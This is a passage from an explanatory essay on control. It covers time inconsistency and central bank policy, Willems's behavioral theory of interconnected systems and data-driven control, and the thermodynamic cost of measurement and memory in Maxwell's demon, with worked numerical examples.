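A plan made today still treats its first year differently, because no earlier promise covers that year. In the unemployment example, if people already expect zero inflation this year, the best plan is to have 2.5 per cent now and promise zero in every later year. A government that made a new plan next year would again want inflation in the plan's first year. Michael Woodford proposed that governments take a "timeless perspective" and do now what they would have promised if they had made the plan long ago. In this example, that means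 zero inflation from the first year.

Economists now use such methods routinely. In *Monetary Policy with Model Uncertainty* (2005), for example, Svensson and Williams extend a standard technique of optimal control to economies where expectations matter and the policymaker is unsure which model is right. Chatelain and Ralf quote a textbook in which Lars Ljungqvist and Thomas Sargent write that later work, including some by Kydland and Prescott in 1980, overturned Prescott's pessimism about control theory.

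However, the mathematics finds the best promise without giving anyone a reason to keep it. An engineer can't ignore the reactor's current temperature, but next year's government can ignore m. (Who would enforce the charge of 4 is Hurwicz's question about guardians again.)

Control theorists also discovered time inconsistency before economists did. In 1973 the electrical engineers Marwan Simaan and José Cruz studied games in which a leader announces a plan and a follower responds. They proved that the plan that is best for the leader at the start of the game is generally no longer best later on. Kydland cited their work in 1975. By 1977 Simaan worked about five minutes' walk from Kydland and Prescott's university, but he did not learn of their paper until years later.

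Chatelain and Ralf blame the exaggerated claims of 1976 and 1977 for a long delay in applying newer control methods to economic policy. They argue that Lucas, Kydland and Prescott selected the tools that supported fixed rules, though their chronology is better evidence for the delay than for the motives. They also show that the terms of the debate changed meaning. Friedman used "discretion" for any reaction to the business cycle. In 1993 John Taylor proposed a formula under which the central bank raises its interest rate by more than one percentage point for each point rise in inflation. Friedman would have called that discretion and an engineer would call it feedback, but Taylor presented it as a rule. Kydland and Prescott's argument is against choosing policy afresh each year, and it still allows a government to commit itself to a feedback formula.

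### Keeping a promise for the sake of the next one

A government that cannot bind itself may still keep its word to protect its reputation. Barro and Gordon (1983) worked out an example in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*. Suppose people expect zero inflation as long as the government delivers it, but if it breaks its word, they expect 5 per cent for one year before trusting it again. In the unemployment example, breaking the promise lowers this year's loss from 25 to 12.5 but raises next year's from 25 to 50. The government keeps its promise if it gives next year's losses at least half the weight of this year's.

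If that weight is only 0.3, the government can credibly promise 1.25 per cent but not zero. By breaking the 1.25 per cent promise, it would gain (5 − 1.25)²/2, or about 7, and lose 0.3 × (25 − 1.25²), also about 7, from the punishment. As in Barro and Gordon's model, the result lies between discretion and the ideal rule, and is closer to discretion when the government cares less about the future.

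Reputation doesn't guarantee a good result. If people expect 5 per cent every year whatever the government does, it has no reason to deliver anything else. In 1990 V. V. Chari and Patrick Kehoe described in general terms which plans a government would keep to, given what people would expect if it didn't. They called these plans sustainable. There are usually many of them, just as there were many constitutions that Myerson's officials could follow.

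Reputation also requires people to see what the government has done. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, builds on a model by Andrew Atkeson and Kehoe in which a central bank can either control the growth of the money supply or fix an exchange rate. People can't observe money growth directly, and other shocks also affect inflation, so they have to punish the bank whenever inflation is very high, even though it has done nothing wrong. Anyone can observe the exchange rate, so people don't punish the bank by mistake when it fixes that instead. A bank that can commit itself picks whichever method controls inflation more tightly, but one that can't may prefer to fix the exchange rate even if this makes inflation somewhat more variable.

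Stokey also defends rules on the simpler ground that some governments are incompetent, greedy or short-sighted. If such governments are likely enough, a rule that is hard to change can be worth having, because it restrains them a lot and a good government only a little.

### Handing the decision to somebody else

Kenneth Rogoff suggested in 1985 that a government could appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. Suppose the banker minimises u² + 4 × inflation² in the unemployment example. Inflation then settles at 1.25 per cent instead of 5, and the loss by the public's measure falls from 50 to about 26.6. But such a banker does too little about unemployment when an unexpected shock hits.

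The best-known evidence comes from Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers, who in 1993 compared 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988. Countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation. Inflation averaged about 3 per cent a year in Germany and Switzerland, and over 7 per cent in Italy, New Zealand and Spain. Independence had no clear connection with growth or unemployment, as the model predicts.

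But a correlation among 16 countries can have other causes. Adam Posen argued that where the financial industry strongly opposes inflation, it secures both an independent central bank and low inflation. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron found that independence explained little of the variation in inflation once they allowed for other differences between countries. Laws are also a poor measure of independence where governments ignore them. Alex Cukierman and colleagues found that in developing countries, the turnover of central bank governors predicted inflation better than the law did.

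Even if central bank independence lowers inflation, it may not do so by removing the temptation Kydland and Prescott described. Blinder, vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve in the mid-1990s, wrote that he never felt or saw that temptation there. Bennett McCallum argued that delegation only moves the problem, because a government tempted to inflate is also tempted to overrule or replace its central banker. Delegation works if replacing the banker is slower or more embarrassing than changing a policy, which is plausible but depends on the country's politics.

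### If the model explains policy, who is left to advise?

All this advice assumes that a government can follow it. Once a model includes the government's goals and constraints, it also predicts the government's policy. Economists who study trade policy named this the determinacy paradox in the 1980s. If political forces already determine a tariff, telling the government to lower it seems as pointless as telling a monopolist to lower her prices.

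Sargent and Sims disagreed about how to respond. Suppose that a central bank has for years raised its interest rate by half a point for each point of inflation, and an economist recommends one and a half points instead. In the approach that Sargent helped to develop, the economist estimates people's tastes and technology from past data, treating the old rule as a given, and then calculates how people would behave under the new one. Sargent acknowledged in 1984 that this approach is uneven, because it assumes that the public has always made the best choices and that the government has not, but will start to when it hears the advice. If the government had already been making the best choices, the economist would have nothing to recommend.

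Sims objects that people with rational expectations would not have treated the old rule as permanent, because they would have known that economists were studying it and that the bank might change it. Chemla and Hennessy, in *Equilibrium Counterfactuals*, formalize this objection by including the economists in the economy they study. Suppose a firm decides how much to borrow while economists are estimating how firms respond to taxes, and the government will use their estimate to set next year's tax. The firm's borrowing already reflects the tax it expects them to recommend. Economists who assume that the firm expects no change will misinterpret its behaviour, and can even get the direction of an effect wrong.

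Sims thought that most policy advice concerns choices made under existing rules, such as this month's interest rate, rather than new rules. *Policy Analysis with Econometric Models* (Sims, 1982) describes how academic economists had come to see the usual method, projecting the effects of several policies and picking the best, as discredited. In *Monetary Policy Models* (Sims, 2007), he writes that many economists took Lucas to have shown that choosing this month's interest rate was trivial or irrelevant. But central banks make that choice every month, and they rarely change their whole approach to it.

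In Sims's account, the government can be part of the model and still have a choice. The public doesn't know everything the government knows, so part of each decision looks random to the public. The policymaker still has to make that decision, and an adviser helps her by working out the consequences. Aumann's model similarly treated Ann's choice as uncertain to Bob but still hers to make. Herschel Grossman's 1984 paper on counterfactuals draws a related distinction between forecasts, which require a theory of what the policymaker will choose, and counterfactuals, which describe what would follow from a policy she may never choose.

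Later work supports Sims when the decision is small. Leeper and Zha (2002), in *Modest Policy Interventions*, call an intervention modest if it doesn't significantly change people's beliefs about which policy regime they live under. A quarter-point rise in interest rates by a central bank that often makes such changes would usually qualify, and Lucas's objection then has little force. Kocherlakota (2018) shows that, under fairly weak conditions, a policymaker making one in a long series of similar decisions can find her best response by regression on past data.

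Neither result covers a new rule, such as the change from half a point to one and a half. In 2023 Alisdair McKay and Christian Wolf showed that past data can sometimes answer this kind of question too. Suppose that after an oil shock the central bank raised its interest rate by 1 point this year and half a point next year, and an economist wants to know what would have happened under a rule that kept the rate unchanged. She needs estimates of two other effects:

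- A surprise rise of 1 point this year lowers this year's inflation by 0.2 points.
- News this year of a 1-point rise next year lowers this year's inflation by 0.3 points.

To cancel the bank's response, she subtracts all of the first effect and half of the second. Without that response, inflation this year would have been 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.35 points higher. She includes the news because people under the other rule would have known from the start that next year's rate would stay the same. If she simply subtracted a new surprise each year, she would be assuming that people never learn the rule.

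The method works only if a rule affects people solely through the interest rates it leads them to expect, and if the effects are proportional and additive. Many standard models meet these conditions, but the example of Lucas's baker does not, because the rule also changes what she can infer from a price. Economists also have good estimates of the effects of only a few kinds of news about future policy. In 2024 Tomás Caravello, McKay and Wolf used theoretical models to fill in the missing effects, so the answer again depends partly on a model of how people form their expectations.

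## Can control be described without a controller that acts on a plant?

Treating an economy as a plant fails when its parts anticipate the controller. Reactors and doors don't anticipate a controller, but the control theorist Jan Willems argued that even in engineering, the usual description of one device acting on another often misrepresents how the devices work.

In that description, signals travel round a loop in one direction. Sensors measure the plant, the controller computes a response, and actuators carry it out. The plant also receives other inputs, such as disturbances and target settings. In the chemical reactor, a thermometer measures the temperature gap, a microprocessor multiplies it by −0.7, and a valve adjusts the heating. Willems (1997) calls this "intelligent control" in *On Interconnections, Control, and Feedback*. He traces the idea to modern interpretations of James Watt's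 steam-engine governor and considers it deep and useful, but not universal.

### A resistor has no input

Ohm's law relates the voltage V across a resistor to the current I through it by V = RI. If the resistance R is 100 ohms, a battery that holds the voltage at 10 volts produces a current of 0.1 amps, and a source that forces 0.1 amps through the resistor produces a voltage of 10 volts. The law doesn't identify either quantity as the cause. Willems, in *The Behavioral Approach to Modeling and Control of Dynamical Systems*, therefore treats a model as an exclusion law, which separates the combinations of values that can occur from those that can't.

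An engineer could still label one quantity the input for convenience, but the labels may not fit a block diagram when systems are joined. For a water tank with two pipes, it seems natural to treat the pressures at the pipe ends as inputs and the flows as outputs. When a pipe joins two such tanks, the pressures at the joint become equal, and the flow out of one tank equals the flow into the other. The joint therefore links an input to an input and an output to an output, but a block diagram always links an output to an input. *Interconnected Systems* (Willems, 2008) quotes the control engineer K. J. Åström, who in 2006 called block diagrams "unsuitable for serious physical modeling".

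### Systems as sets of trajectories

Willems defines a dynamical system as a triple (T, W, B), where T is a set of times, W is the signal space, or the set of values the variables can take, and B is the behavior, or the set of all trajectories the system's laws allow. For the reactor, T is the sequence of minutes, W is the set of pairs (x, u) of a temperature gap and an input, and B is the set of all sequences of pairs that satisfy x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + u(t). Adam and Dahleh (2019), in *On the Abstract Structure of the Behavioral Approach to Systems Theory*, stress that different equations can describe the same behavior, so a system's properties should depend on its behavior and not on the equations chosen to describe it.

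The controller is a system too, and its behavior contains every sequence that satisfies u(t) = −0.7 x(t). Joining two systems means letting them share variables, so that only trajectories in both behaviors remain:

| Gap | Input | Satisfies the reactor's law | Satisfies the controller's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 12, 14.4 | 0, 0 | yes | no |
| 10, 9, 8.1 | −7, −6.3 | no | yes |
| 10, 5, 2.5 | −7, −3.5 | yes | yes |

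Control is then the intersection of the plant's behavior and the controller's. An intersection is the same in either order, so the mathematics doesn't distinguish a system that acts from one that responds.

### A controller made of a spring and a damper

Willems's main example is the device that closes a door automatically. Let θ be the angle by which the door is open, M its inertia, F the turning force from the closer and E the push from anyone using the door. Ignoring friction in the hinges, the door obeys

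Mθ″ = F + E,

where θ″ is the angular acceleration. The closer contains a spring, which pulls the door shut, and a damper, which resists movement:

F = −Dθ′ − Kθ.

Together they give Mθ″ + Dθ′ + Kθ = E. Suppose M is 4 and K is 1 in standard units, and someone opens the door to 60 degrees and lets go. If D is 1, the door would swing 27 degrees past closed, so it would bang into the frame. If D is 3.6, it would overshoot by about a tenth of a degree. A stronger spring closes the door faster but makes it harder to open.

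The door closer controls the door without a sensor, an actuator or a signal. Willems points out that the door and the closer play symmetrical mechanical roles. One could still call the door's angle the closer's measurement and the force its response, but the signal diagram would then treat the force as an effect of the closer and a cause of the door's motion.

The diagram also suggests problems that don't exist. If the closer has inertia m, its law becomes F = −mθ″ − Dθ′ − Kθ. A signal processor following this law would differentiate its measurement of θ twice, which control courses advise against. A sensor error of 0.01 degrees that oscillates 50 times a second would become an error of almost 1,000 degrees per second squared in the computed acceleration. A real closer has no such error because it doesn't measure anything.

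Willems keeps the words "plant" and "controller", but thinks only a system's history justifies the distinction. For example, we call a door closer a controller because somebody attached it to the door for a purpose.

### Which behaviors can a controller achieve?

A controller usually shares only some of the plant's variables. Let w be the variables we want to influence and c the ones the controller shares. For the door, w is the pair (θ, E) and c is the pair (θ, F). Two sets of trajectories then determine what any controller can do:

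- The manifest behavior P contains every w that the plant's laws allow with some c. For the door, this is every combination of movement and push, since the force F = Mθ″ − E always makes the equation true.
- The hidden behavior N contains every w that can occur while c is zero throughout. If θ and F are both zero, E must be zero too, so N contains only a shut door that nobody pushes.

Willems and Harry Trentelman proved in 2002 that, for linear systems whose laws don't change over time, a controller can achieve a behavior B if and only if

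N ⊆ B ⊆ P.

Praagman and Trentelman (2005), in *Parametrization of All Regularly Implementing Controllers*, describe such results as the limits of performance of a given plant. The argument is short:

1. Adding a controller only removes trajectories, so B must lie within P.
2. A linear controller always allows c to be zero, so it can't remove anything in N.
3. Conversely, suppose B lies between N and P. Choose the controller that allows exactly those c that can occur together with some w in B. Every w in B then survives.
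4. If some other trajectory w′ survives with a certain c, there is a w in B that can occur with the same c. By linearity, w′ − w can occur with c equal to zero, so it is in N and therefore in B. Adding w shows that w′ is in B as well.

For the door, this condition allows any linear behavior, including the one that the spring and damper produce. The lower limit matters more if the controller shares only the force F and not the angle. N then contains every movement of a door without a closer, including drifting at a constant speed forever, so no controller of this kind can guarantee that the door comes to rest. The upper limit matters if w also includes the door's speed, because no controller can make the speed differ from the rate of change of the angle.

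*Stability, Contraction, and Controllers for Affine Systems* (Wieringa, Padoan and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to laws with a constant term, such as the law of a door closer whose spring relaxes when the door is 30 degrees open. It also shows that if any controller of this wider kind can sensibly make a system settle, a linear one can too, but that the constant term lets the designer choose where the system settles.

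The theorem counts some behaviors as achievable that no device could produce. For example, a controller with the laws θ = 0 and F = 0 achieves the behavior N, in which nobody pushes the door. No device can stop people from pushing, so Willems separately requires the controller to leave disturbances free. *Behavioral Systems Theory Meets Machine Learning* (2026) calls a similar requirement liveness. It lists this as the designer's third question, after whether the desired behavior is contained in the plant's behavior and whether the control variables can bring it about.

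### Controllers with too many laws

A similar problem arises when a controller shares all of a plant's variables. For the reactor, the laws x = 0 and u = 0 allow only the trajectory in which the temperature is always on target. Willems proved that interconnection can stabilise any linear plant with at least one free variable, even if the plant's inputs do not affect its unstable part, and remarked that the result "invites protest".

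Requiring the interconnection to be regular rules out this trick. An interconnection is regular if its number of independent laws, which equals its number of outputs, is the sum of the plant's and the controller's. The reactor has one law for its two variables. The controller u = −0.7x adds a second, independent law, so the interconnection is regular. The controller with x = 0 and u = 0 has two laws, which would bring the total to three, but two variables can satisfy at most two independent laws, so that interconnection is not regular. As Wieringa and colleagues put it less formally, the controller supplies more outputs than the plant has inputs.

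Willems left open whether some irregular interconnections should count as control. One example is stabilising an upside-down pendulum by nailing both its base and its weight in place, which he called a harsh measure.

The limits on regular interconnection depend on whether the plant is controllable. In Willems's theory, a system is controllable if it can move from any trajectory in its behavior to any other after some delay. The reactor is controllable, since an input of 38 takes the gap from 10 to 50 in a minute. If a controller can share all the variables of a controllable linear plant, regular interconnection can achieve any linear behavior contained in the plant's behavior. Madhu Belur and Trentelman found that if the plant is not controllable, every trajectory of the plant must also be the sum of one in the desired behavior and one in the plant's controllable part. This means it must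 be possible to steer the plant into the desired behavior, whatever it has been doing.

### Connecting systems that are already moving

An intersection contains complete trajectories, from the distant past to the distant future, but a real controller starts at a particular moment. Julius and van der Schaft, in *Compatibility of Behavior Interconnections*, ask when two systems with separate pasts can have a common future. They call an interconnection compatible if every pair of pasts allows this, and uniformly compatible if this holds at every moment.

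For linear systems, uniform compatibility depends on how many numbers it takes to describe each system's present state. If describing the connected system takes as many numbers as describing the two systems separately, the engineer can connect them at any time. Describing the reactor takes one number, the gap, and describing the controller u = −0.7x takes none, because it has no memory. Describing the two together still takes one, so a microprocessor can take over at any time. Describing the door takes two numbers, its angle and its speed, and so does describing a closer with its own inertia. Once attached, the door and closer share the same angle and speed, so two numbers describe them both instead of four. The installer therefore has to match their angles and speeds before connecting them, for example by shutting the door and attaching the closer at rest.

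Julius and van der Schaft call an interconnection weakly compatible if it becomes possible after such preparation. Every regular interconnection of linear systems is weakly compatible, though some weakly compatible ones are not regular. A designer can still achieve the same behaviors with regular controllers alone, because any behavior that a weakly compatible controller produces can also be produced by a regular one.

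Willems also proved that a regular interconnection can always be drawn as a feedback loop, in which each system's outputs are the other's inputs. But the controller in this loop may have to differentiate its input, as the door closer does, unless the numbers add up as they do for the reactor.

### Why engineers keep inputs and outputs

Willems acknowledged that many controllers are signal processors. For example, the voltage at the input of an operational amplifier, a common electronic component, determines the voltage at its output, but forcing a voltage on the output does not produce the corresponding voltage at the input. He thought that the input/output structure was often necessary for logic devices, and that the signal diagram would become more important as these devices got cheaper.

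Such controllers also have to respect causality. Suppose an engineer describes a controller for the reactor by the law u(t) = −x(t+1). This law defines a valid behavior, and intersecting it with the reactor's gives x(t+1) = 0.6 x(t), so the gap shrinks. But no microprocessor can compute this minute's input from next minute's temperature. This is easy to fix here, because u(t) = −0.6 x(t) gives the same joint behavior using only the present temperature. In general, an engineer who has found a desirable behavior still has to find a controller that can run in real time.

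Leaving causality out at first can also help. *The Intrinsic State Variable in Fundamental Lemma and Its Use in Stability* (2025) starts with a controller designed with fuller information and directly derives from it a controller that uses only past inputs and outputs. This step takes much more work in the classical approach.

The variables of any linear system can be divided into inputs and outputs, but Willems objects to starting with this division because it is often arbitrary, as it is for the resistor. This is a good reason not to build it into a theory of physical systems, though microprocessor designers need not stop using it.

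### Controllers that exchange energy

A door and its closer exchange energy instead of information. Port-Hamiltonian theory describes systems in these terms. Each system has a function H that gives its stored energy, and it meets other systems at ports. A port carries a pair of variables whose product is power, such as force and speed, or voltage and current. In a common form, the equations are

dx/dt = (J − R)∇H(x) + Gu and y = Gᵀ∇H(x).

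Here x is the system's internal state, ∇H lists how the energy changes with each part of x, and u and y are the port variables. J describes how energy moves within the system without loss, and R describes friction and similar losses. The stored energy therefore changes at the rate yᵀu, the power entering through the port, minus the rate of loss.

The moving door has kinetic energy ½M(θ′)², and the closer's spring stores ½Kθ². Someone who opens the door to 60 degrees leaves about 0.55 joules in the spring. After she lets go, the spring passes energy to the door, and the damper turns energy into heat at the rate D(θ′)² until none is left. The door must come to rest because the total energy keeps falling while it moves. The closer needs no power supply. Willems asked in 1997 what controllers without an energy source can achieve in general, a question he considered practically important.

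Kirchhoff (2026), in *Interconnection of port-Hamiltonian systems is not dynamical*, explains that joining port-Hamiltonian systems through their ports gives another port-Hamiltonian system, so engineers can build models of circuits, robot arms and gas networks piece by piece. After joining two systems, engineers usually eliminate the port variables from the equations. Kirchhoff found that this is harmless at each instant, but that over time the simplified equations can have extra solutions for which no suitably regular port variables exist. This happens only if the rules for routing power vary with the system's state. In the most commonly studied cases, the equations have the same trajectories with or without the port variables.

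Energy doesn't capture everything about a connection. Willems objected to bond graphs, a related method, because mechanical connections make positions equal, not just speeds. A door closer whose spring relaxes at 30 degrees can move at the same speed as the door at every moment and exchange power with it in the usual way, but still leave the door ajar.

### Control from recorded data

Willems's theory has had its greatest recent influence through a result now known as the fundamental lemma, which he published in 2005 with Paolo Rapisarda, Ivan Markovsky and Bart De Moor. If a system is its set of trajectories, then enough recorded trajectories should be able to replace its equations. The lemma specifies how much data is enough.

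Suppose an engineer doesn't know the reactor's law but has recorded two steps:

| | Gap | Input | Next gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First minute | 10 | 0 | 12 |
| Second minute | 12 | −10 | 4.4 |

She wants to know what an input of −5 would do when the gap is 10. Adding 0.4 times the first row to 0.5 times the second gives a gap of 4 + 6 = 10, an input of −5 and a next gap of 4.8 + 2.2 = 7. She gets the correct result, 1.2 × 10 − 5 = 7, without estimating the coefficient 1.2.

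She can find a controller in the same way, by looking for a combination of rows with a gap of 1 and a smaller next gap. Adding 0.016 times the first row to 0.07 times the second gives a gap of 1, an input of −0.7 and a next gap of 0.5. So the rule u = −0.7x halves the gap every minute. The survey *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes this calculation for plants with many variables.

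In general, the engineer cuts a long record into overlapping windows of L steps. The lemma covers controllable linear systems without noise. If n numbers describe the system's internal state, the recorded input must be persistently exciting of order L + n, which means that every input sequence of length L + n is a linear combination of the recorded input's windows of that length. The possible trajectories of length L are then exactly the linear combinations of the recorded windows. For the reactor and windows of two steps, the order is three, which requires at least five recorded inputs. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the two rows above were enough for what the engineer needed.

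Data-enabled predictive control, introduced in 2019, is a working controller based on the lemma. At every step, it searches for combinations of recorded windows that begin with the plant's most recent inputs and outputs. It picks the combination with the best predicted future among those that stay within the plant's limits. It applies the first input of that future, then repeats the calculation with the new measurement.

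Noise is a problem for this method because combinations of noisy windows are no longer exact trajectories. Engineers usually allow small mismatches and penalise combinations that rely on them too heavily. *Gaussian behaviors and stochastic data-driven control* (2026) argues that the theory itself needs a version that includes randomness. Nonlinear plants are also difficult because adding two of their trajectories doesn't generally give a third. *Data-driven predictive control of nonlinear systems using weighted regularization* (2026) and *Trajectory Manifolds for Nonlinear Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) address this problem. For linear plants, *A Unified Framework for Robust Data-Driven Model Predictive Control with Terminal Ingredients* (2026) uses the lemma to design controllers that hold the plant at a chosen operating point without exceeding its input limits. *Behavioral Data-Driven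 Optimal Trajectory Generation for Rotary Cranes* (2026) applies the method to cranes, and *Grid-Connected, Data-Driven Inverter Control, Theory to Hardware* (2025) applies it to inverters in electricity grids.

To collect useful data, somebody also has to vary the input for reasons that don't come from the plant. If the rule u = −0.7x had been running while the engineer made her record, the rows would have been (10, −7, 5) and (5, −3.5, 2.5). The second row is half the first, so she could not combine them to work out what any other input would do. Economists have the same trouble when a central bank always sets its interest rate according to inflation. The experimenter who varies the input stands outside the system, much as the traveller stood outside her table.

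### Who picks the controller?

Willems divides the problem of control into three tasks: describing the set of admissible controllers, describing the properties the controlled system should have, and finding an admissible controller that gives it those properties. The engineer does all three, and she is not one of the systems in the intersection. She chooses the door closer's inertia, spring and damper, just as the reactor's engineer chose the number 0.7.

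Interconnection therefore removes the Cartesian separation between the closer and the door but keeps it between the engineer and both of them. Someone who found the two already joined could work out from their movements that D is 3.6, but not which had been fitted to which. The preference for a door that doesn't bang explains why D is 3.6 and not 1, but it isn't part of the closer's behavior or the door's.

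## What does it cost a controller to measure and remember?

A door closer measures nothing, but the chemical reactor's controller has to read a thermometer every minute. Control theory usually ignores the energy this takes. Thermodynamics, the physics of heat and work, has to account for it, because a controller that could observe single molecules without using energy could run an engine on the heat of the air in a room.

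The physicist James Clerk Maxwell described such a controller in 1867. A wall with a tiny door divides a box of gas, and both halves start at the same temperature. A being beside the door opens it only for fast molecules coming from the right and slow ones coming from the left. The left half heats up and the right half cools down, although the being does no work on the gas. This seems to break the second law of thermodynamics, by which no engine running in a cycle can turn heat from a single-temperature source into work with no other effect. Norton (2016), in *The Worst Thought Experiment*, quotes Maxwell's description of a being whose "faculties are so sharpened that he can follow every molecule". Lord Kelvin later named the being Maxwell's demon.

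Sagawa and Ueda (2011), in *Information Thermodynamics*, describe Maxwell's demon as a feedback controller because it measures the molecules' speeds and moves the door accordingly. The gas is its plant. Maxwell included every molecule of the gas in his story but didn't say what the demon is made of or where it keeps its observations.

### An engine with one molecule

In 1929 the physicist Leo Szilard reduced the demon's task to one question with two possible answers. His engine is a box that holds one molecule and stands in a heat bath, a large body at a fixed temperature T.

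1. The demon slides a partition into the middle of the box. The molecule is equally likely to be on either side.
2. The demon looks to see which side it is on.
3. The partition can slide like a piston. The demon ties a weight to it so that the weight rises as the partition moves towards the empty side.
4. The molecule keeps hitting the partition and slowly pushes it to the end of the box. The bath replaces the energy that the molecule loses.
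5. The molecule has the whole box again, and the demon starts over.

A gas of one molecule in a volume v exerts an average pressure of kT/v, where k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The molecule's volume grows from V/2 to V, so the work it does is

W = ∫ (kT/v) dv = kT ln V − kT ln (V/2) = kT ln 2.

At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Collecting the 0.55 joules stored in the door closer's spring would take about 2 × 10²⁰ cycles.

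After one cycle the weight is higher, the bath has lost some heat, and the box is back in its original state. The only other change is that the demon now holds a record of "left" or "right".

### Where is the missing cost?

*A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025) recounts that Szilard assumed any measurement produces a certain amount of entropy. Entropy measures disorder, and another form of the second law is that the entropy of a closed system can't fall on average. In 1951 Léon Brillouin supported Szilard with a model in which the demon has to shine light on the molecule to see it, which takes more than kT ln 2 of work. But this showed only that one way of measuring takes that much work.

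In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, found instead that resetting a memory must give off heat. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, explain the argument with a memory that can be in state 0 or state 1. If both are equally likely, the memory has an entropy of k ln 2. Resetting it to 0, whatever it held before, lowers its entropy to zero. By the second law, the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2 of entropy, so the memory must give off at least kT ln 2 of heat, a result known as Landauer's principle.

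In 1982 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, applied the principle to the demon, and *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014) credits Oliver Penrose with the same idea independently. Bennett constructed a memory that can record a measurement without any work. The difference between measuring and resetting lies in whether the step can run backwards:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
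| Measuring | molecule left, memory 0 | molecule left, memory 0 |
| | molecule right, memory 0 | molecule right, memory 1 |
| Resetting | memory 0 | memory 0 |
| | memory 1 | memory 0 |

The state after a measurement still determines the state before it. This isn't true of a reset, which Landauer therefore called logically irreversible. The demon could clear its memory without a reset by running the measurement backwards, but only while the molecule is still on the side where the demon found it. Once the molecule has pushed the partition away, its position no longer matches the record, and the demon has to erase the record. Erasure takes at least kT ln 2 of work, which is exactly the amount the demon gained. A demon with a large blank memory can postpone erasure for many cycles, but its memory eventually fills with old results.

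This became the standard explanation, but *Temperature as Joules per Bit* (2024) points out that if erasing information requires energy, this doesn't by itself mean that measuring requires none.

### What is an imperfect measurement worth?

Real instruments make mistakes, and a demon that trusts a wrong reading has to push the partition against the molecule. Takahiro Sagawa and Masahito Ueda worked out the limit for any measurement, first in *Second Law of Thermodynamics with Discrete Quantum Feedback Control* (2007). The average work that a controller can extract from a system in a bath at temperature T satisfies

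W ≤ −ΔF + kT I.

ΔF is the change in the system's free energy, the part of its energy that it can deliver as work at a constant temperature. Without measurement, the second law gives the same formula with I equal to zero. I is the mutual information between the system's state x and the reading y,

I = Σ p(x, y) ln [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))],

which measures in nats how much the reading reduces uncertainty about the state. One bit is ln 2, or about 0.693 nats.

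Szilard's box returns to its starting condition, so ΔF is zero. A perfect reading gives I = 0.69, and the limit is 0.69 kT, which the engine reaches. If the reading is wrong 10 per cent of the time, then

I = ln 2 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.9 ln 0.9 ≈ 0.37,

so the demon can extract at most 0.37 kT. A tenth of the readings are wrong, but the value of the measurement falls by nearly half.

To get this much work, the demon must allow for the chance that its reading is wrong. Suppose it reads "left". If the molecule was actually on the right, moving the partition all the way to the right would squeeze the molecule into no space, which would take unlimited work. Sagawa and Ueda show that the demon should stop when the left part fills 90 per cent of the box, matching the probability that the reading is right, and then remove the partition. A correct reading yields kT ln (0.9/0.5) = 0.59 kT and a wrong one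 uses 1.61 kT, so the average yield is 0.9 × 0.59 − 0.1 × 1.61 = 0.37 kT. An overconfident demon that continued to 99 per cent would average only 0.22 kT.

### Adding up measurement and erasure

The bound covers the box but not the demon. Sagawa and Ueda (2008), in *Minimal Energy Cost of Thermodynamic Information Processing*, add a memory in contact with the same bath. Let H be the uncertainty of the recorded results, which is ln 2 if both are equally likely, and let ΔF_M be the average change in the memory's free energy when it records a result. Then

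- measuring takes work of at least ΔF_M − kT(H − I)
- erasing takes work of at least kT H − ΔF_M
- the two together take at least kT I.

H and ΔF_M cancel in the sum. The demon can extract at most −ΔF + kT I of work from the system and must do at least kT I of work on its memory, so demon and system together yield at most −ΔF. This is the ordinary second law, which allows no net work over a complete cycle.

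How the cost divides between measuring and erasing depends on how the memory is built. Suppose it is another box with one molecule and a partition, where the compartment for 0 fills four-fifths of the space and the compartment for 1 fills one-fifth. To erase the record, the demon moves the partition to the middle, which on average yields 0.22 kT, removes it, and compresses the molecule back into four-fifths of the box, which costs 0.22 kT. Erasure is then free. But whenever the demon records a 1, it has to squeeze the molecule into the small compartment, at a net cost of 1.39 kT. It does this half the time, so measuring costs 0.69 kT on average. The table compares three cases, with all figures in units of kT:

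| | Even memory, perfect reading | Even memory, 10% errors | Uneven memory, perfect reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least work to measure | 0 | −0.325 | 0.693 |
| Least work to erase | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Least total | 0.693 | 0.368 | 0.693 |
| Most work from the engine | 0.693 | 0.368 | 0.693 |

The work needed for measurement can be negative because a memory that records partly at random gains more disorder than the information it stores accounts for, and this extra disorder can deliver work, as an expanding gas does. Szilard and Brillouin were therefore wrong that measurement must always require work, and Landauer's figure of kT ln 2 for each erased bit holds only if the memory's two states have the same free energy. Only the total work of measurement and erasure has a fixed lower limit.

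For quantum systems, Sagawa and Ueda's results need further assumptions, such as that the feedback step is a perfectly reversible quantum process. *Universal validity of the second law of information thermodynamics* (2023) derives work limits for general measurement and feedback without these assumptions.

### Demons in the laboratory

In *Information heat engine*, Toyabe, Sagawa and colleagues (2010) used information to make a particle climb. The particle was a pair of plastic beads, each 287 nanometres across, pinned to a glass plate so that it could only rotate. An electric field acted like a spiral staircase that rose about 1.1 kT per turn. Collisions with water molecules knocked the particle from step to step, more often down than up. Every 44 milliseconds, a computer checked the particle's position through a microscope. If the particle was in a chosen region, the computer switched the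 field 1.1 milliseconds later, so that its next move would probably be upwards.

The particle gained 0.062 kT per cycle more free energy than the switching supplied as work. It was in the chosen region in only 5.9 per cent of the checks, so each check provided 0.22 nats of information on average. The engine converted 28 per cent of what the bound allows. When the computer reacted too slowly, the particle went down the stairs instead. A microscope, a camera and a computer acted as the demon, and the result doesn't include the electricity they used.

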